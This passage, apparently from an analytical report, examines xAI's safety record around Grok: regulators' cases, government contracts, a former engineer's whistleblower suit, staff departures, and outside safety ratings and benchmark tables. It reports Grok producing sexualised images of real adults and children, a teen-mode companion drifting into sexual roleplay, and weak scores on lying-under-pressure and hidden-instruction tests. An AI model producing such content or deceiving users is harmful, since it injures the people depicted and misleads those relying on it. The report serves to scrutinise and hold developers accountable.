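Britain's case is further along. Ofcom opened it after the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child abuse images online, said Grok had produced sexualised images of adults and children, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). On 14 October, Ofcom moved to deciding whether X had broken the law, and narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. It dropped the question of age checks because X had fixed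 the gaps Ofcom found. Before making a final decision against X, Ofcom must issue a provisional one and let the company respond. The case concerns X as a service, so it doesn't settle who is responsible for images from Grok's separate app, where some of the later problems occurred.

The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act, but it had not decided the Grok case by 3 December. That week a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce the existing one. Le Monde reported in March that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. The suspicion has not been proven, but if it is correct, the company did not simply fail to foresee a risk.

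### Customers, investors and the American government

Grok's setbacks have had little visible effect on xAI's business with the US government. In July 2025, less than a week after Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million and gave similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned xAI's award in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that September, citing Grok's record of offensive and inaccurate answers. The same month, the government's purchasing agency agreed to let federal agencies use Grok for 42 cents per agency.

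In January 2026, the week Ofcom opened its case, Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's unclassified and classified networks alongside other AI systems. Branch reports that the Energy Department was also trying Grok for answering questions and drafting documents at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons. The department's inventory listed Grok's testing and impact assessment as still in progress.

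Branch argues that federal guidance requires agencies to reassess an AI system when serious new risks appear, and to stop using it if they can't reduce those risks. The episode gave agencies some reason to question xAI's testing and honesty, which they have to rely on when they cannot inspect a model themselves. An official might reasonably object that Livermore doesn't use Grok to edit strangers' photographs, and that a bad image tool is weak evidence of how well Grok summarises a report. Even so, agencies could have paused their use of Grok to review xAI's testing and honesty with little disruption.

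The government has also taken the side of Musk's companies in court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Justice Department supported X's attempt to overturn an EU fine. In July the department had moved to intervene in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre. Neither case concerned Grok's images, but a company with this kind of support has less reason to fear regulators.

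Users did not leave in large numbers either. By SpaceX's figures, Grok's AI features gained about 28 million monthly users in the quarter that included the scandal. The scandal didn't prevent this growth, but it didn't necessarily cause it, since some users may have come for the image tools and others for a new model or out of curiosity.

Investors were just as calm. xAI announced its $20 billion funding round on 6 January, when the spread of sexualised images was at its peak, though the investors had presumably agreed to it earlier. In June, the public bought SpaceX shares even though the investigations were publicly known. A boycott of Grok would not have reduced the rent the company receives from Anthropic.

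### Was the liability large enough?

None of the cases over Grok's images had led to a reported fine by early December 2026. The EU fined X €120 million (about $137 million) in December 2025, but that was for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and poor access to data for researchers. X is contesting that fine in court.

The table compares actual and possible penalties with the AI division's revenue, which was $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $82 million a day. The state figures depend on how many violations a court counts, so the counts in the table are only examples.

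| Penalty | Amount | Equivalent in AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico: 100 violations at $5,000 | $0.5 million | 9 minutes |
| Virginia: 30,000 violations at $2,500 | $75 million | 22 hours |
| EU fine on X, not over Grok's images | $137 million | 40 hours |
| EU maximum: 6% of a year's revenue | $1.8 billion | 22 days |
| UK maximum: 10% of a year's revenue | $3.0 billion | 5 weeks |

The last two rows use only the AI division's revenue, so the maximum fine would be higher if regulators counted the rest of SpaceX. The division's revenue was about a tenth as large in mid-2025, so a percentage fine would have been smaller when xAI released the tool. But xAI was also losing billions then and could less easily afford one.

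Small penalties should still have been enough to justify a basic filter. Suppose a second model could inspect each picture for one cent. Checking all 4.6 million images from the period CCDH studied would have cost $46,000. A company that saw even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $137 million fine should have paid that, because its expected loss was $137,000, about three times as much.

That leaves two explanations. xAI may have considered a penalty almost impossible, or not thought about it at all. Or it may have been more concerned about the attention it would lose by adding a filter. Virginia argues the second, saying that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature", and xAI had advertised Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy" questions that other chatbots refused. To take invented numbers, if 7 million of the new users came for the image tools and each was worth $20 to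 the company, they would cover a fine the size of the EU's. The risk of such a fine might therefore be enough to justify the expense of a filter, but not the loss of those users as well.

The threat of losing access to a market seems to have worked better than the threat of damages. Seven months of warnings changed little, but X announced its first serious restriction within a week of the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia and the start of Ofcom's case. A company loses users as soon as it is blocked, whereas a lawsuit may cost it money years later. X has also fixed narrower problems when a regulator identified them, as it did with age checks in Britain. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposals to correct the breaches behind the €120 million fine, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). So enforcement can change what Musk's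 companies do, at least where regulators are checking. In January the restrictions reached X, which regulators were watching, before they reached Grok's own app.

Fear of lawsuits also poorly explains the order of xAI's precautions, because it should lead a developer to guard first against harms that victims can trace to the developer. xAI had filters for dangerous biology and chemistry by August 2025, although victims of a weapon would struggle to prove that Grok had helped to make it. Six months later, plain requests for sexualised pictures of people who had not consented still mostly succeeded, even though those victims could find the evidence posted under their own photographs.

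## What staff and former staff say

xAI's documents and failures show what the company did, but they seldom show who decided it or why. Since January 2026, several people who worked there have offered answers. They broadly agree that safety had few staff and little standing inside the company, but disagree about how far Musk was to blame.

### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX listed its shares. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) says he joined xAI in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* says he worked on post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text, and later led work on the tools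 xAI's researchers used to develop Grok. He was therefore well placed to know how the company trained and tested the model.

Kim says he warned repeatedly that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including encouraging discrimination and spreading weapons of mass destruction. In his account, Musk expected proper safety testing, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, disobeyed Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed. Kim says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to xAI's leaders.

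Neither company immediately responded to these allegations. They need two kinds of evidence, and Kim could be right that xAI neglected safety but lose on the claim that it dismissed him because he complained. xAI's own documents partly support the first claim, since the company wrote in August 2025 that earlier generations of Grok would help with serious crimes. The second depends on emails, personnel records and what Ba was thinking.

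A lawsuit also affects how a witness describes events. California's main whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected breaches of the law, but not those who only consider a product dangerous. Kim's lawyers therefore have a reason to present his warnings as being about illegal acts, whatever words he used at the time.

Kim has money at stake too. He wants xAI to restore shares he forfeited and to pay punitive damages, according to LeoDex's *xAI Engineer Sues Elon Musk Over Grok Safety Warnings and Wrongful Termination*. Suing in the week of the listing probably increased the pressure on SpaceX to settle. But because he wants his shares back, he has little to gain from ruining the company. His suit also cites Grok's sexualised images of real people, but he left three months before xAI gave all X users the editing tool, so he is not an inside witness to that decision.

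### Three people in two hundred

The share of a developer's resources that goes to safety is the most direct measure of whether wealth makes it careful. Kim testified to the New York City Council's technology committee on 16 October 2026 that only three of the company's 200 technical employees (1.5%) worked on safety training during his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

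"Safety training" presumably means teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests and behave well. Kim may not have counted people who built filters, ran tests or dealt with abuse on X, and his lawsuit gives him a reason to present a low figure. But even if he missed two safety staff for every one he counted, the share would have been 4.5%.

Lack of money is a poor explanation for such a low figure. Raising the share to 10% would have taken 17 more people. At $1 million a year each, they would have cost $17 million a year, or about 3.5% of what Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4. Experienced safety researchers are hard to recruit, but xAI could have reassigned some of its other 197 engineers. In Seoul it had promised "sufficient resources" for this work, and three people seem too few to meet that promise.

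Kim's figure can't be used to compare xAI with its rivals unless their safety staff are counted in the same way. SpaceX's accounts report AI as a single segment, so they don't show what share of spending goes to safety.

Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that Kim also told the committee his boss had called safety work useless because AI would kill everyone anyway. If the boss meant it, his belief in the danger led him to neglect safety. The remark could also have been a bleak joke. It matters more if the boss was Ba, whom Kim's lawsuit identifies as his supervisor. Ba led both research and safety at xAI, according to Fortune (2026), so the person responsible for improving Grok quickly would then also have decided how much safety could slow that work.

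xAI had a chance to answer Kim at the same hearing. It had missed the council's first hearing on 5 October, where Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared, according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions,’* (2026). After a subpoena and the threat of court action, it sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs, who testified by video. She said under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal and his allegations. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, told reporters that she believed this was a lie.

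Menin offered no proof, and a government affairs manager might well know little about a personnel dispute. But the lawsuit had been public for four months, and Kim was testifying that day. xAI could have sent someone from its safety staff, who might have corrected the figure if it was wrong.

Menin also told Castillo Madrid that she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds. Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team could look into it, so xAI evidently had some kind of safety team by then. According to Calibre800's *NY CONSIDERA ‘INACEPTABLES’ LAS EXPLICACIONES DE SPACEX* (2026), Kim told the committee that xAI considered tasteful nudes acceptable. If so, some of Grok's sexual images resulted from policy rather than a filter failure, though a policy that allows nude pictures of imaginary adults need not allow users to undress real people.

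Menin has also introduced a bill that would let whistleblowers keep part of any penalty recovered from an AI company that breaks the law. This would encourage more people to come forward, but also give them a financial motive that the company's lawyers could point to.

### Who left, and why

Other people with safety duties left besides Kim. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit* names three who announced their departures, without giving a reason, in the weeks before the image scandal of January 2026. Vincent Stark was head of product safety, Norman Mu led safety for post-training and reasoning, and Alex Chen led work on Grok's personality and behaviour.

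Their departures may have made it easier for xAI to release the image tools without proper checks. The staff may have left because management had already lost interest in checks, or because they had better offers. Whatever the reason, much of xAI's senior safety staff had gone by the time its worst safety failure began.

Fortune reports that two founders, Ba and Tony Wu, also announced their exits in February, within about a day of each other, leaving six of the original 12. Ba thanked Musk and said he would remain a friend of the team. MindStudio, citing TechCrunch, reports that Musk was the only founder left by the end of March. Musk has said that xAI wasn't built correctly the first time and had to be rebuilt.

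Not all of these departures were protests about safety. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024, and Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm. Former employees quoted by The Decoder complained about sexual content and weak safety standards, but also that xAI was stuck copying its rivals. Several people used money from the SpaceX merger to start their own companies, so the deal that gave xAI access to SpaceX's wealth also helped experienced staff leave.

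SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained that SpaceX's listing papers did not mention the founders' exodus after the merger, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026).

### Two anonymous witnesses

The harshest accounts of safety at xAI come from two former employees quoted anonymously in The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (February 2026). One called safety a "dead org" at the company. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever", and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. The article also attributes Grok's turn towards sexual content partly to xAI letting its safety team go and keeping very little safety review.

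Other outlets repeated these claims, including Futurism (*Safety Last*), The Decoder and MEXC (*Everyone’s job is safety*, 2026), so the claims can look better supported than they are. If such complaints were three times as likely to come from a careless company as from a careful one (an invented figure), a reader who started at even odds should put the odds of carelessness at 3 to 1. A reader who mistook the four articles for independent reports would multiply by three for each one and reach 81 to 1.

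People who leave a company happily also have little reason to call a reporter, while those who stay have jobs and shares to lose. The Decoder quotes one description of working there: "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants." If that is accurate, the silence of current staff is very weak evidence of whether they agree with the critics.

Taken literally, "zero safety" is wrong. xAI had filters for dangerous biology and chemistry by August 2025, before the interviews, and published an alignment audit in April 2026, after them. The witness may have meant that nobody could use this safety work to stop a release, which would fit what happened with the image tools.

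The claim about Musk has more support. In February 2025, xAI was already offering an "Unhinged Mode", which its help page said would give "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive" replies, Fortune reported. Intelligibberish writes that before the image scandal, Musk was "really unhappy" about restrictions on content. He had also publicly celebrated Grok's lack of inhibition, so the claim that he wanted fewer refusals doesn't depend on an anonymous source.

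Musk replied to the reports that "everyone's job is safety", which does not contradict the claim that the old team had gone. His idea is reasonable in one respect, because a separate safety department can give everyone else an excuse to ignore the subject. But engineers who are rushing to finish a model are badly placed to judge whether it should wait, and making safety everyone's job does not give anyone the authority to stop a release.

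Kim's account seems to conflict with this one, since he says Musk wanted safety testing and Ba resisted it. Kim may have had a tactical reason to blame Ba. He was also describing the period before September 2025, while the two anonymous witnesses left later. But both accounts could be true if Musk sees safety as preventing catastrophe and limits on offensive or sexual content as censorship. That would explain why xAI filtered questions about weapons months before it seriously restricted sexualised pictures of real people. It would also mean that Musk's control of xAI did not guarantee that his managers did the safety work he wanted.

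### The adviser

Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said in July 2025 that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He had no obvious financial reason to defend xAI, since his salary was one dollar and he held no shares. But he did have a reputation to protect, because the public knew him as the company's safety adviser.

He has clearly influenced xAI's tests, since he helped create both WMDP and MASK. As an adviser he can recommend tests, but the company decides whether a bad result delays a release. His influence on the company's decisions is much less clear, because xAI broke its own limit on MASK within a week of setting it and later removed the limit.

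In early June 2026, the Center for AI Safety named Devin Kim as its president, days before he sued. Kim was xAI's most prominent internal critic, and Hendrycks, who runs the centre, is an adviser to xAI. Hendrycks evidently did not regard Kim's dismissal as a reason to distrust him. This counts modestly in Kim's favour, but it doesn't show why xAI dismissed him. The centre also campaigns for AI regulation, so Kim's testimony serves its aims.

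### The laws Musk supported and opposed

The best evidence that Musk is sincere is probably his support for SB 1047, a California bill that would have regulated the most expensive AI models. In August 2024 he wrote that it was a tough call and would upset some people, but that the state should probably pass the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Musk supported SB 1047, which would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about five times as much of each, so the bill would have covered xAI. The company would have had to publish a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The bill would also have protected employees who warned the state about such harm.

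His support may have been partly strategic, because xAI was behind in 2024 and a common rule would also have slowed the leaders. But someone who sincerely believed that competition makes developers careless would want a common rule too. His support doesn't explain why xAI voluntarily did so little of what the bill would have required. Less than a year after the veto, xAI released Grok 4 without a finished safety framework, although Musk could have ordered one.

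xAI's court challenge to AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, seems to point the other way. Musk could consistently support rules against catastrophe and object to disclosing how his company trains its models. The effects may not be so neatly separate, though. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could nullify other transparency laws, including some already in force. One that might be at risk is the California act that now requires xAI to publish its safety framework.

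## How outside tests and ratings place xAI among its rivals

On standard safety tests, Grok does about as well as the average leading model, but outside graders put xAI near the bottom of the industry. The tests measure how a model answers questions, while the grades also cover what the company releases, whom it lets check its work and what happens when something goes wrong.

### Grok on a teenager's account

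Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media and technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the phone app, the website and the public bot on X. The testers used accounts for people aged 13 to 17, and in the app they sometimes said they were teenagers and sometimes posed as adults. They tried text, voice, images, video and the companion characters, with the app's Kids Mode on and off. They avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that most teenagers wouldn't know.

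The testers rated Grok "unacceptable" overall and on seven of their eight principles, and "high" risk on the eighth, its use of data. The website did not check ages. In the app, users who said they were under 18 got a restricted version with a single companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations, Good Rudi began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and engaged in sexual roleplay. When a tester described hearing voices, Grok responded with a theory about government surveillance through "smart drywall". In mid-January, after X had announced its restrictions on image editing, the testers could still easily make revealing deepfakes from a free account.

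Good Rudi is the most informative of these failures, because xAI had recognised the risk to children and built something to reduce it. Either nobody at the company had talked to the panda for long enough to find the problem, which took patience and very little money, or somebody had and xAI released it anyway.

Common Sense Media gives examples but no failure rates, so a reader can't tell whether a failure happened once or in half of all attempts. It didn't run the same tests on rival chatbots in this assessment, and it says other chatbots also miss signs of mental illness. The assessment is good evidence that Grok was unsuitable for teenagers, but it doesn't establish that Grok was worse than its rivals.

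### Grok on the standard tests

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about every six months. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, its staff collected results from four public sets of safety tests:

- HELM Safety, from Stanford University, combines five tests of jailbreak resistance, social bias and similar matters. Other AI models judge most of the answers.
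- AIR-Bench, which Stanford also runs, makes 5,694 requests that break laws or company policies and counts how many the model refuses.
- TrustLLM, from 45 research institutions, covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness.
- The Center for AI Safety's dashboard combines six tests, including MASK, the test of lying under pressure.

Higher scores are better on the first three, and lower scores are better on the last.

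| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 (Z.ai) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Max (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
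| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |

Grok 4.3 was third of eight on the Center for AI Safety's tests and in the middle or lower half on the others. It tied with Google's Gemini on three averages and beat it on the fourth. These ties are less exact than they look. Gemini's HELM average seems to leave out a score of zero on the bias test, and if the test were left out for both models, Grok would lead by 0.94 to 0.87. Gemini's AIR-Bench average is lower than all four of the scores it should combine, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. Still, nothing in the table suggests that xAI trains an unusually dangerous model.

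Grok's results varied widely across the tests behind these averages. It did far better than any other model on a test of needless cruelty in text adventure games, scoring 3.9 against 17.2 for the next best (lower is better). It was also second best at refusing hazardous virology questions, close behind Claude and well ahead of GPT-5.5. But it did much worse on a test of AI agents' resistance to malicious requests and hidden instructions, scoring 90.1 against 41.5 for GPT-5.5 and 68.0 for Gemini (again, lower is better). xAI had found a similar weakness in Grok 4.20 in its own tests, and its card for Grok 4.6 left the subject out.

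Grok 4.3 scored 48.3 on MASK, close to what Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 scored on the standard questions. xAI reported 27% for Grok 4.20, but it used its own modified version of the test, which was therefore probably much easier. The Center for AI Safety has no obvious reason to make Grok look bad, since Dan Hendrycks, who runs it, advises xAI.

Wealth doesn't predict these results well. Alibaba's model came first on HELM Safety and Z.ai's came first on AIR-Bench, although both companies almost certainly have less computing power than Google. But the tests set a fairly low standard, and one of the institute's reviewers described passing them as "basic functionality". The index grades mostly measure the company behind a model and, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, don't certify how safely the model behaves in use either.

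### How the institute grades companies

The July index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Staff at the institute gather the evidence, mostly from public documents, and send each company a 35-question survey. A panel of seven volunteers then grades each company from A to F. The panel includes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the governance researcher Robert Trager.

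Each reviewer grades only the areas in their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each area, then averages the six area grades. An A counts as 4, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 |
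| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave xAI a D and ranked it fourth of eight companies, but the ranking meant little because only 0.19 points separated xAI from last place. In the July 2026 edition, xAI received an F and came seventh of nine. This result is more meaningful because xAI's score fell by 0.52, the largest fall after DeepSeek's, while the other seven companies in both editions lost an average of 0.11. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined, but a stricter panel would probably have marked the leaders down as well.

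No company did well, and even OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with all their money and computing power, earned no better than a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers accused the four highest-ranked companies of weakening earlier promises to pause development near danger thresholds. The record of xAI's rivals, like xAI's own, is therefore evidence against the claim that enough resources guarantee caution.

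### Why xAI fell to an F

The grades suggest a reason for the fall other than the sexualised images that Grok made in the winter of 2025–26, although those images seem the obvious explanation. The table also includes results from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), in which xAI came fourth of seven with a score of 1.23.

| Area | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
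|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | D | D− |
| Current harms | D+ | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C− | D | F |
| Information sharing | C+ | C | D |

xAI already had an F for current harms in December 2025. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), the evidence for that edition stopped on 8 November, weeks before the images flooded X. The July reviewers did criticise the images, which may have lowered xAI's score further within the F range. But governance and information sharing account for about three-quarters of the drop in its letter grades.

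Both areas depend heavily on what a company tells outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies, and Google DeepMind and Meta had shared some details of theirs, but xAI had done neither. It also failed to return the institute's survey for the first time. The reviewers found xAI mostly silent on policy, apart from Musk's personal support for the California bill SB 1047. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, which fits Devin Kim's later testimony about how few employees worked on safety.

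xAI's rivals also involve outsiders more in testing their models. OpenAI gave early versions of GPT-5.5 to several outside groups, including the American and British governments' AI institutes. Anthropic did the same with the British institute, while Google and Meta hired specialist firms. The model card for Grok 4.1 names no outside testers. xAI does pay people who find ordinary security flaws in its products, but its programme explicitly excludes the behaviour of its models. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works on a wide range of dangerous biology questions, and OpenAI has offered $25,000. Ten prizes at Anthropic's rate would cost less than a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent training Grok 4.

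xAI's D− for risk assessment may be too harsh. The institute gave its reviewers the November 2025 card for Grok 4.1, although its evidence cutoff was 3 June 2026. By then xAI had published the Grok 4.20 card, which included its best safety work so far, an alignment audit. Using the newer card might have raised the grade to a D+, like Meta's. That would have added 0.1 to xAI's overall score and left it in seventh place.

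The evidence also predates xAI's June 2026 framework and the longer cards that followed. An edition covering the second half of 2026 might rate xAI higher for the new procedures, or lower for removing its numerical limits and dropping the audit.

### SaferAI's reading of the frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, gave xAI 0 out of 5 in its first ratings, which TIME reported in 2024. xAI ranked last of six companies and had not yet published even a draft framework.

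*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a later and more detailed comparison, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it. xAI's framework scored 16%, tying for eighth place with that of the chipmaker NVIDIA. The median was 18%, and Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%.

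| What the framework covers | xAI | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22% | 16% | 32% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 21% | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 5% | 21% | 41% |
| Assigning responsibility | 16% | 20% | 49% |

xAI did better than most at describing how things could go wrong. Only Meta scored higher for modelling how a risk turns into harm. But xAI had the lowest score of the twelve for saying what it would do to prevent that harm. This is a strange combination for a company short of expertise, since the people who worked out the steps in making a biological weapon presumably had ideas about how to block them.

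A company that copied its competitors' best clause on each subject would score 54%, more than three times xAI's score. All twelve frameworks are public, so copying the text would cost almost nothing, but no company has done it, possibly because keeping the promises would cost more.

Stelling and colleagues scored only whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. Their scores are therefore evidence about promises, and weaker evidence about conduct than the incidents and independent tests. The researchers also say that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third.

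### How far to trust the grades

With only a few reviewers, one person's opinion can matter a lot. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the reviewers disagreed. If four people had graded each area and one of them had given xAI a full letter more throughout, its score would have risen by 0.25, to 0.90, just above Z.ai's. Three of the four would have had to grade that much higher for xAI to pass Meta's 1.32. The panel's judgement that xAI is well behind the leading American developers is therefore fairly secure, but its rank among the lower-scoring companies is not.

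Ratings based on public documents can also miss careful testing that a company doesn't publish. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, so xAI may look worse than it is. But if xAI did have evidence of careful work, it could easily have described that work in the survey, as five of the nine companies did. Disclosure is also part of being careful, because people can't correct mistakes in a test they don't know about.

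The institute also has its own agenda. It describes itself as "fighting for a human future" and says it publishes the index to put pressure on companies' reputations. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A reader who thinks such a ban is foolish could reasonably ignore that indicator, but it is one of 37. xAI's worst problems in the index, such as images of undressed children and the lack of a whistleblowing policy, would count against the company under almost any view of AI.

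SaferAI and the institute both score xAI low, but the institute grades frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Their agreement on frameworks is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### Two rankings of nine companies

Testing the weak version of the claim, that richer developers tend to be more careful, requires comparing the July 2026 scores with a ranking of the companies by resources. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power in use in December 2025 cover only five of the nine companies. The table ranks the other four below xAI, in the order Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral, on the assumption that each had less computing power. Placing them below xAI is reasonable, since Epoch found one of China's largest sites to be much smaller than Colossus 2, but their order is a guess.

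| Company | H100-equivalents | Resource rank | Safety rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Assumed lower | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Assumed lower | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Z.ai | Assumed lower | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Mistral | Assumed lower | 9 | 9 | 0 |

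The squared differences add up to 20, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 20) / (9 × 80) ≈ 0.83.

This is a strong correlation. With nine companies, ρ has to reach about 0.70 to be statistically significant by a conventional test. The order of the last four companies by resources is a guess, but rearranging them gives values from 0.67 to 0.90, so ρ falls below that threshold only in the least favourable case.

Excluding xAI and reranking the other eight companies raises ρ only slightly, to 0.86. xAI is fifth in computing power and seventh in safety, a small exception to the pattern. Z.ai is a larger exception, with much less computing power than xAI and a higher safety score. Among the five companies with actual estimates, xAI strengthens the pattern because it comes last in both rankings. There, ρ is 0.70 with xAI and 0.40 without it. Neither figure means much, since with five companies only a perfect match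 would pass the significance test.

The correlation is weaker if resources are measured by the largest single data centre, where xAI leads. Moving xAI to first place and keeping the others in the same order reduces ρ to 0.53, which could easily be chance. People who describe xAI as the richest and least careful developer are using this measure, perhaps without noticing. Total computing power seems the better measure, because a developer can draw on all its sites for safety work.

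Even so, the correlation probably exaggerates the effect of wealth, because large companies publish more. Stelling and colleagues give this bias as a reason for scoring only the frameworks. In their comparison, wealth made no visible difference to how much a framework contained. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, five of the world's most valuable companies, averaged 18.6%, and the other seven companies averaged 19.4%.

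Money may have affected whether a company wrote a safety framework at all. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised one in Seoul and did not publish it. The six include Mistral and Z.ai, and all are far smaller than those five. Perhaps a company needs some minimum of money and staff to do this kind of work. xAI passed any plausible minimum long ago, and beyond that point other things may decide how well a company does the work.

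Comparing a company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Between July 2025 and June 2026, xAI's computing power grew several times over and SpaceX bought the company, but xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65. Meta's score rose from 1.06 to 1.32 over the same three editions, so the graders were not simply getting stricter with every company outside the top three.

### What else could explain the pattern

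The three companies with an F, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023, and the other six are older. If age had nothing to do with safety, the three youngest of the nine companies would have a 1 in 84 chance of taking the bottom three places. That figure overstates the evidence, because anyone who looks through enough possible causes will find one that fits. But late entry does explain why xAI is so close to two companies with far fewer chips, and wealth can't. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues also predicts that companies take more risks while they are behind. However, xAI's score fell as the company got older, which counts against explaining it by late entry.

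The effect of founder control is harder to test. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through special shares, much as Musk controls SpaceX, and Meta came fourth, so a controlling founder doesn't guarantee a low score. Meta's improvement would fit the idea that such a company can change quickly when its founder wants it to, though the index has no direct evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted.

The effect of a company's wealth is hard to separate from that of its home country, since the five companies with the most computing power all have American owners. The reviewers thought that Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely reflected Chinese regulation, as neither company has published a framework. China requires security assessments and labels on AI-generated content. Those rules could explain why both companies finished above xAI, but DeepSeek is subject to the same rules and finished below it. Mistral came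 last although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI laws.

xAI's product may explain more of its position than any of these. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C− for current harms, while xAI received an F. Without that area, xAI's letter grades would average slightly higher than either of theirs. Google DeepMind got a C for current harms with a model that did about as well as Grok on the standard tests. Grok's image tool on X set xAI apart. Meta, the other large social media company in the index, got a D− for current harms, the next-lowest grade among the American developers. The reviewers mentioned its record on children's safety.
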